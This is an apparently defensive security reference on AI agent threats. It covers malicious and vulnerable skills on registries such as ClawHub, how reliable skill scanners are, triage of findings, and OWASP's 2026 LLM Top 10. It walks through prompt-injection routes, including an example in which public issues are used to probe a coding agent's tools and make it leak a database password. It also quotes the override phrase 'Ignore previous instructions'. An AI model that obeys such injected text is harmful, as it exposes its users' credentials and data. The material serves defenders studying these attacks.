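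Differences in how findings were confirmed matter more for malicious skills. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 by hand but did not have time to review everything their scanners had flagged, so the true number in the sample was probably higher. Trent AI relied on a language model and describes the result as a judgement about how a skill is built, not about its author's intent, so its 4.4% could easily include careless skills that look hostile. *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed 157 malicious skills by their behaviour when run. Koc and colleagues give its sample as 98,380 skills, which works out at a lower rate of 0.16%.

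Timing also affects the percentage. Snyk took its sample in early February, shortly after the ClawHavoc campaign had filled ClawHub with malicious skills, when the registry was still small. Growth alone would have lowered the percentage. If the same 76 skills had remained at the end of May and nobody had added other malicious ones, they would have made up 0.11% of the registry.

The results also depend on which skills are examined. Snyk's scanners found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, which suggests that popular skills are safer. But Trent AI examined only popular skills on ClawHub and reported the highest malicious share of the four. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the registries and methods differ, but popularity is not a reliable sign of safety.

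Some percentages also include repeated copies. Snyk counts a malicious skill again if someone republishes it under a new name or account, and it found more than 40 near-identical skills from one source. If all of those are among the 76, a single attacker produced over half of them. The prevalence is the same whether one attacker uploaded 40 skills or 40 attackers uploaded one each, but blocking one account would be enough only in the first case.

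Finally, some published figures are unreliable. The headline of Snyk's announcement refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but its text says that 1,467 skills had a security flaw of some kind and 76 had malicious payloads. The announcement also says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain hardcoded secrets, such as passwords, while the technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives 0.7%. The report counts 34 such skills, which fits the lower figure much better. Tencent's percentages are inconsistent with a sample of 50,000 skills, because 27,818 skills are 74.6% of only about 37,300.

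### What order the scans support

The scans are reasonably good evidence that a team installing skills from a public registry will encounter many more vulnerable skills than malicious ones. The gap is wide enough that disagreements about method don't change this conclusion. The ratio of suspicious to malicious skills is about 124 to 1 in the ClawHub data, and the ratio of vulnerable to malicious skills is about 20 to 1 in Trent AI's.

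Vulnerable skills shouldn't necessarily rank above malicious ones. A malicious skill can steal passwords as soon as the agent follows it, whereas a vulnerable skill does harm only if an attacker finds it and gets text or files to it. A company can block malicious skills outright, but blocking every suspicious skill would remove more than a third of the registry, including many skills the company's developers need. Limiting what suspicious skills can access is usually more practical.

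Vulnerable skills also matter when a team ranks prompt injection. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch outside content, which attackers can use to reach an agent without changing the skill itself. A team that has installed many of these skills is more exposed to prompt injection than it would be through its email and issue tracker alone.

The scans provide little evidence about supply-chain compromise because they record what a skill contained on one day, and a trusted component can be compromised later. For example, the skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, has the agent check for updates every few hours and download the skill's instructions again. Whoever runs the site could therefore change what every user's agent does without changing the copy that a scanner approved. Registry scans also leave out the ordinary software packages that agents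 install.

The choice of scan can decide whether malicious skills rank above prompt injection. The invoicing company in the earlier example expected 0.5 successful prompt injections a month. It installed 20 new skills a month, and malicious skills worked 60% of the time. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, the figure from ClawHub, the company should expect about 0.04 successful skill attacks a month, and injection clearly ranks first. Snyk's 1.9% raises that to 0.23, which still leaves injection first. Trent AI's 4.4% raises it to 0.53, which puts malicious skills narrowly first.

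All three calculations assume that developers pick skills at random from the registry, but Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of downloads. One popular malicious skill does more harm than a hundred that nobody installs, even though the hundred look much worse in a count of skills. The July campaign that Zenity described involved a small group of related skills with a combined install count above 1.7 million.

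Weighting skills by downloads would help, but download counts are easy to fake, and ClawHub's figures don't separate fake installs from real ones. Tencent reports that researchers at the security company Silverfort found a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's count without logging in. They used it to push a test skill to the top of ClawHub's rankings, where agents that choose their own skills also selected it.

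A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by first listing the skills on its own machines. If the invoicing company does this for its 200 laptops, it will know how many people use each skill and which passwords are within reach. It can then scan perhaps 40 skills instead of 67,453. At ClawHub's rates, it should expect around 15 of the 40 to be suspicious and probably none to be malicious, so someone could read all 15.

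## Deciding whether an informational finding is real

Suppose the invoicing company scans the 40 skills on its laptops and gets several hundred findings. Most accurately describe what a skill does, such as reading web pages or using an API key, but don't show that an attacker could exploit it. The company can't investigate every finding, and a few of those it skips may matter.

### What scanners mean by "informational"

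Cisco makes several scanners for skills and tool servers. The *FAQ* for the one that runs inside code editors defines an Info finding as an observation about structure or metadata "with no security impact", a Low finding as a minor concern, and a Medium finding as a suspicious pattern that someone should investigate. Cisco's *Skill scanner*, a guide to a related product, gives a missing description as an example of Info and an unsigned skill from an unknown signer as an example of Low. Its sample configuration reports only Medium and above, so a team that copies it won't see either finding. *Risk Levels*, from the smaller scanner skillx, defines INFO slightly differently, as something worth knowing about but not concerning enough for a warning.

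Snyk's scanner, mcp-scan, has no informational level. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* divides the scanner's results into issues, which users should address as soon as possible, and warnings, which they should "keep an eye on". A warning can mean that a tool's description contains a word such as "important", or that a skill prompts the agent to compromise the user's machine, for example by installing a backdoor, so a team that dismissed all warnings as informational could miss a serious threat.

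The label is therefore a poor guide to how much a finding proves. Many Medium findings only record a property of the skill. skills.sh's *gh-code-scanning* (2026) shows a Medium warning from Snyk about a skill that reads GitHub security alerts and creates tasks from them. The warning is accurate because outsiders may have written some of the alert text, but it doesn't include a working attack. ClawHub's page for *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a scanner packaged as a skill, lists two Medium findings, one for vague trigger phrases and one for a missing user warning.

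Scanners can also rate a real threat too low. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners and examined their errors by hand. One scanner detected a malicious skill uploading customer data but recorded this as undeclared network access, rated it Medium and let the skill through. Raising the severity of that rule would help little, because it fired on 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones.

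### Harmful, legitimate or wrong

Checking a finding can have three outcomes: the skill is harmful, the scanner correctly detected something that has a legitimate purpose, or the scanner reported something that isn't there.

*AI Agent Skills* (Aguirre, 2026) gives an example of the second outcome from a scan by the security company Safety. A skill for managing email triggered a prompt injection rule because it contained the words "Ignore previous instructions", which were part of a warning to users about prompt injection. For the third outcome, Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for code that runs other code.

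If the scanner is wrong, the team can fix or disable the rule. If the behaviour is legitimate, the team should still ask whether an attacker could exploit it. Aguirre found two popular projects that let an agent run any Python code as a core feature. Neither is malicious, but an injected instruction that reaches an agent using them could do a lot of damage.

Yang and colleagues deal with this by judging intent and harm separately. They call a skill malicious if it is meant to compromise its user, suspicious if they can't determine its intent, risky if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could cause harm, and benign otherwise. Their "risky" skills are roughly what this reference calls vulnerable skills.

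The classification matters considerably even for skills that researchers had already confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 such skills from *Do Not Mention This to the User* and judged only 95 to be malicious, 34 to be benign, and the other 28 to be risky or suspicious.

### Hand checks that found nothing malicious

ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, on Rami McCarthy's website, took the five skills that each of eight scanners scored as most dangerous. This produced 40 results for 35 different skills, which AI agents then reviewed. The page's summary counts none as harmful, 31 as correctly detected but legitimate and 9 as wrong. Its individual entries add up to 35 legitimate and 5 wrong, but they also include no harmful skills.

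About 12 of the 40 results were for security tools, which contain descriptions of the attacks they look for. The scoring also favoured long skills because it added up every finding. One skill reached the top five with 3,255 findings, largely because it relied heavily on ordinary tools for reading and editing files. The reviewing agents compared the findings with the SKILL.md file, so they could have missed harmful code in a bundled script.

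Safety scanned 150 of the top skills on ClawHub and 88 of the top repositories on skills.sh. It flagged 67 of the 238 (28%) and confirmed none as malicious. Early versions of its rules flagged about 30 ClawHub skills for stealing passwords, but all of them were sending a key to Maton, a legitimate service that connects skills to products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A rule can easily detect that a skill sends a key somewhere, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the destination is the right one.

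Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they examined 2,790 findings that had contributed to scanners blocking benign skills. The largest group, 36%, involved access to passwords or local files, and nearly half of those were normal interactions with a service. Another 19% involved code that might be exploitable, but an attacker could control the input in only about 1% of those cases.

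Severity didn't help the maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* identify real findings either. They checked 33 critical findings in their library and judged none of them genuine. One finding they did accept as genuine and fix had a lower severity.

### Hand checks that found malicious skills

Other checks found many malicious skills, including 76 that Snyk confirmed. In its report *ClawMutiny*, Oathe, a company that audits skills, flagged 88 of 1,620 randomly chosen skills (5.4%) as dangerous or malicious. Oathe then reviewed 62 of the flagged skills that another scanner had cleared, and upheld its own verdict on 61.

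Oathe's 5.4% figure should be read with some caution. The company was checking its own work, and of the 88 flagged skills, it rated only 11 "malicious". It later withdrew one of those, leaving 10, or 0.6% of the sample. It rated the other 77 "dangerous", a category that includes at least two skills carrying real malware but also some debatable cases. Oathe classified 93% of the flagged skills as credential harvesting, but acknowledged that its language model tends to mistake ordinary use of API keys for harvesting. It also scored two skills containing the same malware differently, at 25 and 46 out of 100.

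North Echo's *I Scanned 30,000 AI Agent Skills for Malware. Here's What I Found* describes how Christopher Lusk, a security engineer, scanned 30,037 ClawHub skills. He reviewed 589 flagged skills, confirmed 43 as malicious and left 401 as suspicious. The review took about five hours, or 30 seconds per skill, which probably explains why he left so many undecided.

Lusk's results also show why reviewers shouldn't automatically clear a skill that claims to be a security tool. His rule for reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a machine, flagged nine malicious skills and 14 legitimate security tools. But 12 other malicious skills, all part of one campaign, posed as security scanners.

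### Why the sample matters so much

| Check | How it selected skills | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ramimac.me | Highest total scores from eight scanners | 0 of 35 harmful |
| Aguirre | Top skills and repositories on two registries | 0 of 238 malicious |
| Oathe | Random sample of the registry | 10 of 1,620 malicious, 77 more dangerous |
| Snyk | Broad scan shortly after a malware campaign | 76 of 3,984 malicious |
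| North Echo | Whole registry, then selected rule matches | 43 of 30,037 malicious |

Attackers can easily upload many skills, but getting one into the top few hundred is harder. A broad sample therefore includes many obscure malicious skills that a sample of popular skills misses. Snyk's results show this most clearly, because the same scanner found no critical issues in the most used skills on skills.sh but many critical issues elsewhere.

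Small samples are also likely to contain no malicious skills by chance. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, a random sample of 238 will contain none about half the time. Safety's result is therefore only weak evidence that popular skills are safer than average.

The result of a scanner test depends partly on which benign skills researchers choose. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner flagged none of 270 benign skills. But the researchers generated those skills to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that skills from real installations would be a harder test, since legitimate ones routinely run code and use the network.

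### How often a flag is right

Even a good scanner will mostly flag benign skills if malicious ones are rare. If *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches and *f* is the share of benign skills it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 0.3% of skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of benign ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, it would catch 270 of the 300 malicious skills and wrongly flag 4,985 benign ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

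A second scanner with the same accuracy would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first scanner's. It would also flag 243 of the 270 malicious skills but only about 249 of the 4,985 benign ones, so about half of the skills flagged by both would be malicious.

Real scanners often look for the same patterns and make the same mistakes. Suppose the second scanner flags 95% of the malicious skills that the first one caught, but also 30% of the benign skills that the first one wrongly flagged. Only 15% of the skills flagged by both scanners would then be malicious.

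| Evidence | Malicious skills | Benign skills | Chance that a skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 300 | 99,700 | 0.3% |
| One flag | 270 | 4,985 | 5% |
| Two independent flags | 243 | 249 | 49% |
| Two flags with shared errors | 257 | 1,496 | 15% |

If the second scanner only repeated the first one's results, its flag would add no evidence that the finding is real. The same is true of a language model that is given the first scanner's verdict and repeats it.

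The 5% false alarm rate in this example is also optimistic. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner had a 91% detection rate and a 55% false alarm rate. At those rates, only one flag in 200 would be right. Counting alerts wouldn't help much, since malicious and benign skills both had a median of one alert. A flag from the undeclared network access rule that Yang and colleagues examined would likewise raise the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.3% to only about 0.5%.

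In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took 2,887 cases in which Cisco's scanner and their own language model had both flagged a skill, then used a language model to compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is far below the 49% in the example, partly because both tools flagged so many skills. On skills.sh, Cisco's scanner flagged 14% and the language model 27%. At a base rate of 0.3%, a double flag would have been right only about 7% of the time, even if both tools had caught every malicious skill and made independent errors. The study also left out ClawHub, where several malicious campaigns have taken place, because its skills had no GitHub project to compare.

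The 0.52% is not a proven rate of malicious skills, though. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but that is a small sample. A capable attacker can also build a convincing project around a malicious skill, as in the July campaign Zenity described, where the attacker copied a real project.

A team often knows something about a skill that makes the general base rate irrelevant. If one in ten skills from newly created accounts is malicious during a campaign, a flag from the example scanner would be right 67% of the time. The same flag on a skill the company's own developers wrote would probably be right much less often.

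### How harmless findings combine

The base rate calculation is about whether a skill is malicious, so it doesn't help much with findings about legitimate components, which can be harmless separately but dangerous together. Invariant Labs calls one such combination a toxic flow. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out. One tool may provide all three capabilities, or they may come from three unrelated tools.

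Suppose the invoicing company's coding agent has these findings:

- It posts detailed error messages in public comments, including the names of its tools and the inputs they accept.
- It reads issues that anyone can file.
- It can read the project's settings file, which contains the database password.

A scanner might reasonably label the first finding informational, since a tool's name is not a secret. But an attacker could file an issue that causes an error and learn from the agent's reply how it opens files. The attacker could then file a second issue with instructions that fit the agent's actual tools. If the agent followed them, it would post the password in a public comment.

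The first finding could matter a lot if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, raising the per-attempt success rate from 0.1% to 1% would increase the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%. A more precise instruction could have a much smaller effect, but publishing details of the agent's tools gives attackers some of the inside knowledge that participants had in the contest Dziemian and colleagues studied.

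The company should probably fix the third finding first, because moving the password out of the agent's reach would prevent this theft, while hiding the error messages would only make the attack harder. The informational finding is still useful because it led someone to look at the other two.

Yang and colleagues give another example of a finding that seems harmless by itself. A setup script changed the registry the machine would use for future package installs. The scanner detected that this could bring in tampered packages but let the skill through because the change caused no direct harm, although harm would come later, when someone installed a package.

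The company's 40 skills form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, which is far too many to check. Cisco's *FAQ* for its standalone scanner describes an option that looks for coordinated attacks across skills, such as one skill passing data to another, but this can add a lot of noise. *Scientific Agent Skills* reports that 449 of its 988 findings were about groups of skills, and notes that such rules also fire on coincidences. It is usually easier to start with the few actions that would do serious harm, such as sending a password outside the company, and work backwards to what could trigger them.

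### The cost of too many warnings

Treating every informational finding as part of a possible attack would overwhelm a security team. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for more than 84,000 ClawHub skills. The scanner reported at least one finding rated Low or higher for 91.4% of them and at least one rated High for 50.4%. It recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills.

At those rates, the invoicing company would get warnings about 37 of its 40 skills, including High findings for 20, and recommendations not to install 18. Developers who followed all 18 recommendations would lose almost half their skills. After finding that several were false alarms, they would more likely start ignoring the scanner, including its correct warnings. Holzbauer and colleagues similarly worry that flagging a large share of skills reduces trust and confuses users, but they didn't measure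 how people respond.

A few noisy rules may cause much of the problem. In Lusk's scan, a rule that looks for base64, a common way of encoding data as text, produced about 175,000 of the 263,693 findings. Legitimate skills often use base64 for images and examples. Tuning that rule could remove up to two-thirds of the findings.

Teams can also set a severity threshold. The standard workflow in Cisco's *GitHub Actions* guide fails only when a scan has a finding of High or above, so lower findings appear in the results without blocking work. This seems a sensible default for developers, as long as someone on the security team occasionally looks at the lower findings.

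Permanent exceptions are riskier. Cisco's editor scanner leaves approved skills and tools out of later results, and mcp-scan shows an approved tool in green even if it detects an issue. A team that had approved the July campaign's skills by name before they became malicious could have missed the change. An approval should cover one exact version and expire when any file changes.

### A triage sequence

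Five questions can sort most findings without a full investigation of each. They run roughly from easiest to hardest to answer, but a finding should move to the front of the queue if there is any sign that an attacker is already using the flaw.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component installed? | Continue | Close the finding, and block the component if it looks malicious |
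| Can untrusted input reach it? | Raise the priority | Lower the priority of a vulnerability, but not of a malicious skill |
| Does it have authority to do serious harm? | Raise the priority and restrict its access | Leave it for regular maintenance |
| Can the team reproduce the effect safely? | Raise the priority, because the attack works | Lower the priority only if the test was thorough |
| Is there evidence of use? | Respond immediately | Lower the priority only if the logs would have shown it |

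**Is the component installed?** Checking this will eliminate most findings from a registry-wide scan. "Installed" should include components that an agent can add without asking anyone, and unused skills, whose headers still load at startup.

**Can untrusted input reach it?** For a vulnerable skill, this largely determines whether an attack is possible. A skill that summarises web pages can take input from anyone with a website, while one that reads only the company's price list takes input only from people who can edit the list. A malicious skill can be dangerous even if the answer is no, because its author has already put the harmful instructions in it.

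The team should check what the agent can do when it uses the skill, regardless of the permissions the skill declares. If untrusted input can reach an agent with access to passwords, payments or production systems, the team should treat the finding as real even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. Removing unnecessary access is often quicker than proving that someone could abuse it.

**Can the team reproduce the effect safely?** A tester can run a copy of the agent in a sandbox with fake passwords and see what happens. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that at most 1.1% of the flags from a scanner that only reads files were right, compared with 99.6% for a process that also runs the skill. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers had already confirmed the malicious skills in the test by running them.

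A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an injection works 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A malicious skill may also do nothing because its server is offline, as with the fake recovery tool that Tencent examined.

Successful tests need checking too. Oathe's one admitted false alarm came from a log that seemed to show a skill reading password files. Oathe's own monitoring software had opened the files six seconds before the installation began.

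**Is there evidence of use?** The team should look for unexpected connections, changed files and unusual use of any passwords within reach. If it finds any of these, it should isolate the machine, change the passwords and treat the finding as a security incident. If it finds nothing, it should lower the priority only if the logs would have recorded an attack. Many companies don't log what their agents read or send, so for them finding nothing means very little.

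The answers fit the invoicing company's severity decision tree. Untrusted input and authority determine the column, and reproduction and evidence of use determine the row. An informational finding starts in the top row, which covers findings with no known attack. A finding that an agent reads public issues would start at "scheduled" if the agent can also read the database password, and at "defer" if it can only add labels.

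### Why a clean scan does not prove safety

Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation says that a scan with no findings doesn't guarantee that a skill is secure or benign, and that human review remains essential. A clean result means only that the scanner didn't detect a threat in what it examined.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on the attack. With the 90% scanner from the earlier example, a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.3% to about 0.03%. But *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on skills with harmful instructions hidden in images, and none flagged more than 11.1% of them. If a scanner caught only 11% of malicious skills and still wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones, a clean result would lower the chance only from 0.3% to 0.28%.

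Scanners can also miss less exotic attacks. The ramimac.me benchmark included three skills from a known malware campaign. One scanner detected all three, while two others, including Cisco's, detected none. All three scanners ran without a language model, which might have improved their results. Lusk checked eight live skills from the campaign he found, and VirusTotal rated them all benign. When he looked up the attacker's server address separately, 23 of VirusTotal's 94 sources flagged it, but VirusTotal hadn't checked the address when it appeared as text inside a skill.

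Scanners sometimes don't process the whole skill. Yang and colleagues looked at 66 cases in which Cisco's scanner, with a language model, did not detect the harmful part. In 39 of them, the skill's instructions exceeded the scanner's input limit, so the language model never received them. A scanner can also produce a relevant finding and then rate it too low or discard it during review. This happened with between 64% and 90% of the malicious skills missed by scanners with language models.

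A team can reduce these risks by checking which files the scanner read and keeping the findings it discarded. Someone should also read the instructions and scripts of any skill that can access valuable passwords, whatever the scan result. The invoicing company has only 40 skills, so it could start with the few that can reach the database password.

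## Incident records and case reports

Scanning a skill can show what it contains, but not whether it has harmed anyone. To find out what attackers have done, security teams use incident records, which collect many short reports, and case reports, which describe one attack in detail.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to software built on large language models (LLMs), such as support chatbots. It is separate from the Agentic Top 10. In earlier editions, practitioners' votes decided the order. For the 2026 edition, published in early August, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.

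ReversingLabs, a software security company, bases its account of the method on the project leaders' explanation and remarks by Steve Wilson, its co-chair. OWASP built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075 (14%) had no effect on the ranking. OWASP then gave votes 75% of the weight and incident data 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders chose this split so that one noisy year of data could not overturn practitioners' judgement.

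An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP gives the same 2026 order as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which also lists the 2025 positions.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
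| Supply chain | An outside component is hostile or altered | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests run up excessive costs or overload the system | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Users can extract instructions meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
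| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that supplies documents to the model has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Some accounts of the list contain small errors. Invicti says excessive agency rose the most, but unbounded consumption rose further. Help Net Security gives 6,639 as the number of incidents OWASP took from the databases, but that is the number it could classify. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to the list, found that OWASP's main page still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August and stated that there was no newer one. A team that relied on that page would have used the old order, with supply chain third and excessive agency sixth.

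Supply chain fell from third to fourth because excessive agency moved above it, which also pushed poisoning down one place. The drop is not evidence that the supply-chain threat has weakened. SC Media reports that the supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data and model files as well as ordinary software dependencies. Malicious skills would fit there too, since they have no entry of their own.

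The list is only indirect evidence about agents. Its leaders say it covers models used as components inside an application, and that the Agentic Top 10 covers the risk once a model has tools, memory and the ability to cause effects elsewhere. Excessive agency is the closest link between the two lists. It determines how much damage an injected instruction, a malicious skill or a tampered package can do, but it isn't itself an attack.

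### How the incident data affected the order

Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking despite the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have fallen outside the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it rose two places because it was near the top of the incident data.

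Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti all report the weights but not the formula, and the formula matters a lot here. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, so its average would be at least:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, its average rank would be 2, and it would have taken first place from prompt injection.

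OWASP probably combined scores or broad tiers instead of exact ranks. With scores, a large lead in the vote could keep prompt injection first. In an invented example, prompt injection gets 100 points from voters and 5 from incidents, for a total of 76.25, while a risk with 70 points from voters and 90 from incidents totals 75. Prompt injection's first place could therefore depend on how OWASP measured the size of its lead.

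Excessive agency may be the more useful result for agent security teams, because expert judgement and the incident record agree on it. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, says they agree most clearly on that entry. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with its high ranking, telling ReversingLabs that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own security problems. That may be an argument for giving some agents more permissions, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that permissions increase the damage when an agent goes wrong.

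### What a record counts as an incident

A vulnerability database lists software flaws, including many that no attacker has used. A database of AI harms includes events with no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy. Neither kind of database lists only actual attacks. When prompt injection has fewer records than misinformation, the comparison is partly between attacks and ordinary mistakes.

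The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses the term "incident" broadly. The project's website lists more than 7,000 entries, including real attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and findings from security tests. It also has one entry for each type of attack in garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing language models. This dataset may not resemble the one OWASP used, but a team that counted every entry as a criminal attack would badly overstate how often such attacks occur.

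The dataset has a category field, so users can select only the real-world cases. They should treat its severity ratings with caution, though, because the software keeps the highest severity when it merges duplicate entries. For example, an attack that five sources rated Medium and one rated Critical becomes Critical.

### The defence effect and other explanations

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to the money and work that companies put into stopping attacks: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

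Better defenses could plausibly explain a low count of recorded prompt injections. Recent models resist injected instructions much better than older ones in controlled tests, and many companies add filters and approval steps. But a low count could have other causes, because it also depends on how many attacks occur, how many succeed, how many of those are detected and entered in a database, and how many of those records are labeled as prompt injection.

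The invented figures below show five situations that would all produce two records a year.

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Detected | Enter a database | Labelled as injection | Successful attacks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Few attacks | 200 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Poor detection | 10,000 | 5% | 1% | 50% | 80% | **500** | 2 |
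| Filed under consequences | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Databases favour software flaws | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 5% | 80% | 100 | 2 |

The number of successful attacks ranges from 10 to 500, but the public record is the same across that range. OWASP's explanation is also logically weak, because a high count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and a low count supports it too if defences are keeping the count down. Other evidence is needed to show that they are.

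An agent that leaks a file during an attack can still give its user a normal answer, so nobody may notice. In BCG's small survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents monitored or logged their agents. Companies that keep no record of what their agents read will rarely be able to trace a stolen password to an injected email.

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. Prompt injection and supply chain are in the outer ring, where attacks enter. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, where the damage spreads, and information disclosure and misinformation are among the final impacts. An injected email that makes an assistant reveal salaries therefore belongs in at least two categories, prompt injection and information disclosure. If whoever classifies the incident records it by impact, it is counted as disclosure instead of prompt injection.

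The public dataset has a similar problem. Its documentation lists prompt injection (a technique), supply chain (a route) and data exfiltration (a result) as possible values of one "attack vector" field.

Vulnerability databases work best for software flaws in a named product that a vendor can fix. If text in a customer's issue misdirects the invoicing company's own agent, there may be no product or version to list. The company would probably change its settings without publishing anything.

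This also limits how much the defence effect can explain. A filter that stops an attack prevents an incident, but researchers can still report the underlying flaw. Vulnerability databases still gain thousands of SQL injection entries a year, even though developers have fought it for more than twenty years.

Prompt injection attacks may be rare because criminals prefer methods they already know, such as stolen passwords and malware. In that case, the number of attacks could rise quickly if someone made prompt injection easy to profit from.

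ReversingLabs reports Wilson as saying that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the defence effect. If he is right, more attacks should be succeeding, unless other controls stop them. The latest tests by Anthropic and OpenAI instead show models becoming more resistant to attacks, but they don't measure how many criminals are attempting them.

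The filing and database explanations almost certainly account for part of the gap, because they follow directly from how people build these records. Strong defences probably account for some of it too, but OWASP's count can't show how much, so multiplying the number of recorded injections by some factor to correct for defences would be unwise.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What to collect | Result that would support it |
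|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Attacks on real agents and on unprotected decoys | Attackers often compromise the decoys but rarely the real agents |
| Few attacks | Hostile instructions that reach the decoys | The decoys receive hardly any |
| Poor detection | Use of fake passwords placed where agents can read them | Someone uses the passwords, but no alert came first |
| Filed under consequences | A sample of records with separate labels for technique, route and harm | The prompt injection count rises sharply |
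| Databases favour software flaws | Private cases from insurers and incident response firms | Prompt injection is much more common in the private cases |

The invoicing company could run a small version of the decoy test. It would give a copy of its issue-sorting agent fake data, remove the copy's filters, and have it read the same public issues as the real agent. Suppose 50 issues in three months contained hostile instructions. If the decoy obeyed 15 and the real agent obeyed none, the company's defences would probably explain its clean record. If instead no issues had contained hostile instructions, the clean record would be poor evidence that the defences work.

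Relabelling old records would be the easiest test, since it needs no new attacks. Two people could read a few hundred of OWASP's 6,639 records and mark how the attack arrived, what technique it used and what harm followed. They should also read a sample of the 1,075 that OWASP couldn't classify. Vague reports may well involve prompt injection more often than average, because victims often know what leaked before they know how.

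Private cases are harder to get. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that in September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. This should produce better data about commercial agent software, but it probably wouldn't cover an injected issue that misleads an agent a company built for itself.

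### What exploitation catalogues cover

Security teams often use two public sources to see which software flaws attackers are exploiting or may soon exploit. Both depend on CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for individual flaws.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear action that fixes or reduces the problem. A published proof of concept is not enough. US federal civilian agencies must deal with the listed flaws by set deadlines, and many companies follow the catalogue voluntarily.

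The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity for a published CVE in the next 30 days. The model uses information such as the flaw's characteristics, public exploit code and past exploitation attempts, and FIRST updates the scores daily. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of such activity somewhere in the world, not a 2% chance of a breach at a particular company.

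Both sources work well for ordinary flaws in agent software. A Claw Times summary of an OWASP round-up of incidents from early 2026 lists active exploitation of CVE-2025-59528 in Flowise, a tool for building agents. The flaw let attackers run code through the settings for an MCP tool server. A company that uses Flowise can look up the CVE number, check its version and install the fix.

Most of the threats in this ranking don't fit the CVE process. A malicious skill works as its author intended, so there is no flaw for a vendor to patch and usually no CVE number. An injected email gets no number because it is an attack rather than a product. The agent's general tendency to obey such emails has no number either, although a specific flaw in a named assistant can get one. Without a number, a threat can't enter the KEV catalogue, however many people it harms, and EPSS gives it no score.

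Supply-chain compromises are recorded less consistently. In March 2025, CISA added the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a component many developers use in automated builds, to the KEV catalogue after it received a CVE number. Many tampered packages never get a CVE number. The OSV database partly fills this gap by publishing identifiers for known malicious packages, which a team can check against the packages it has installed. There is no equally established list of malicious skills.

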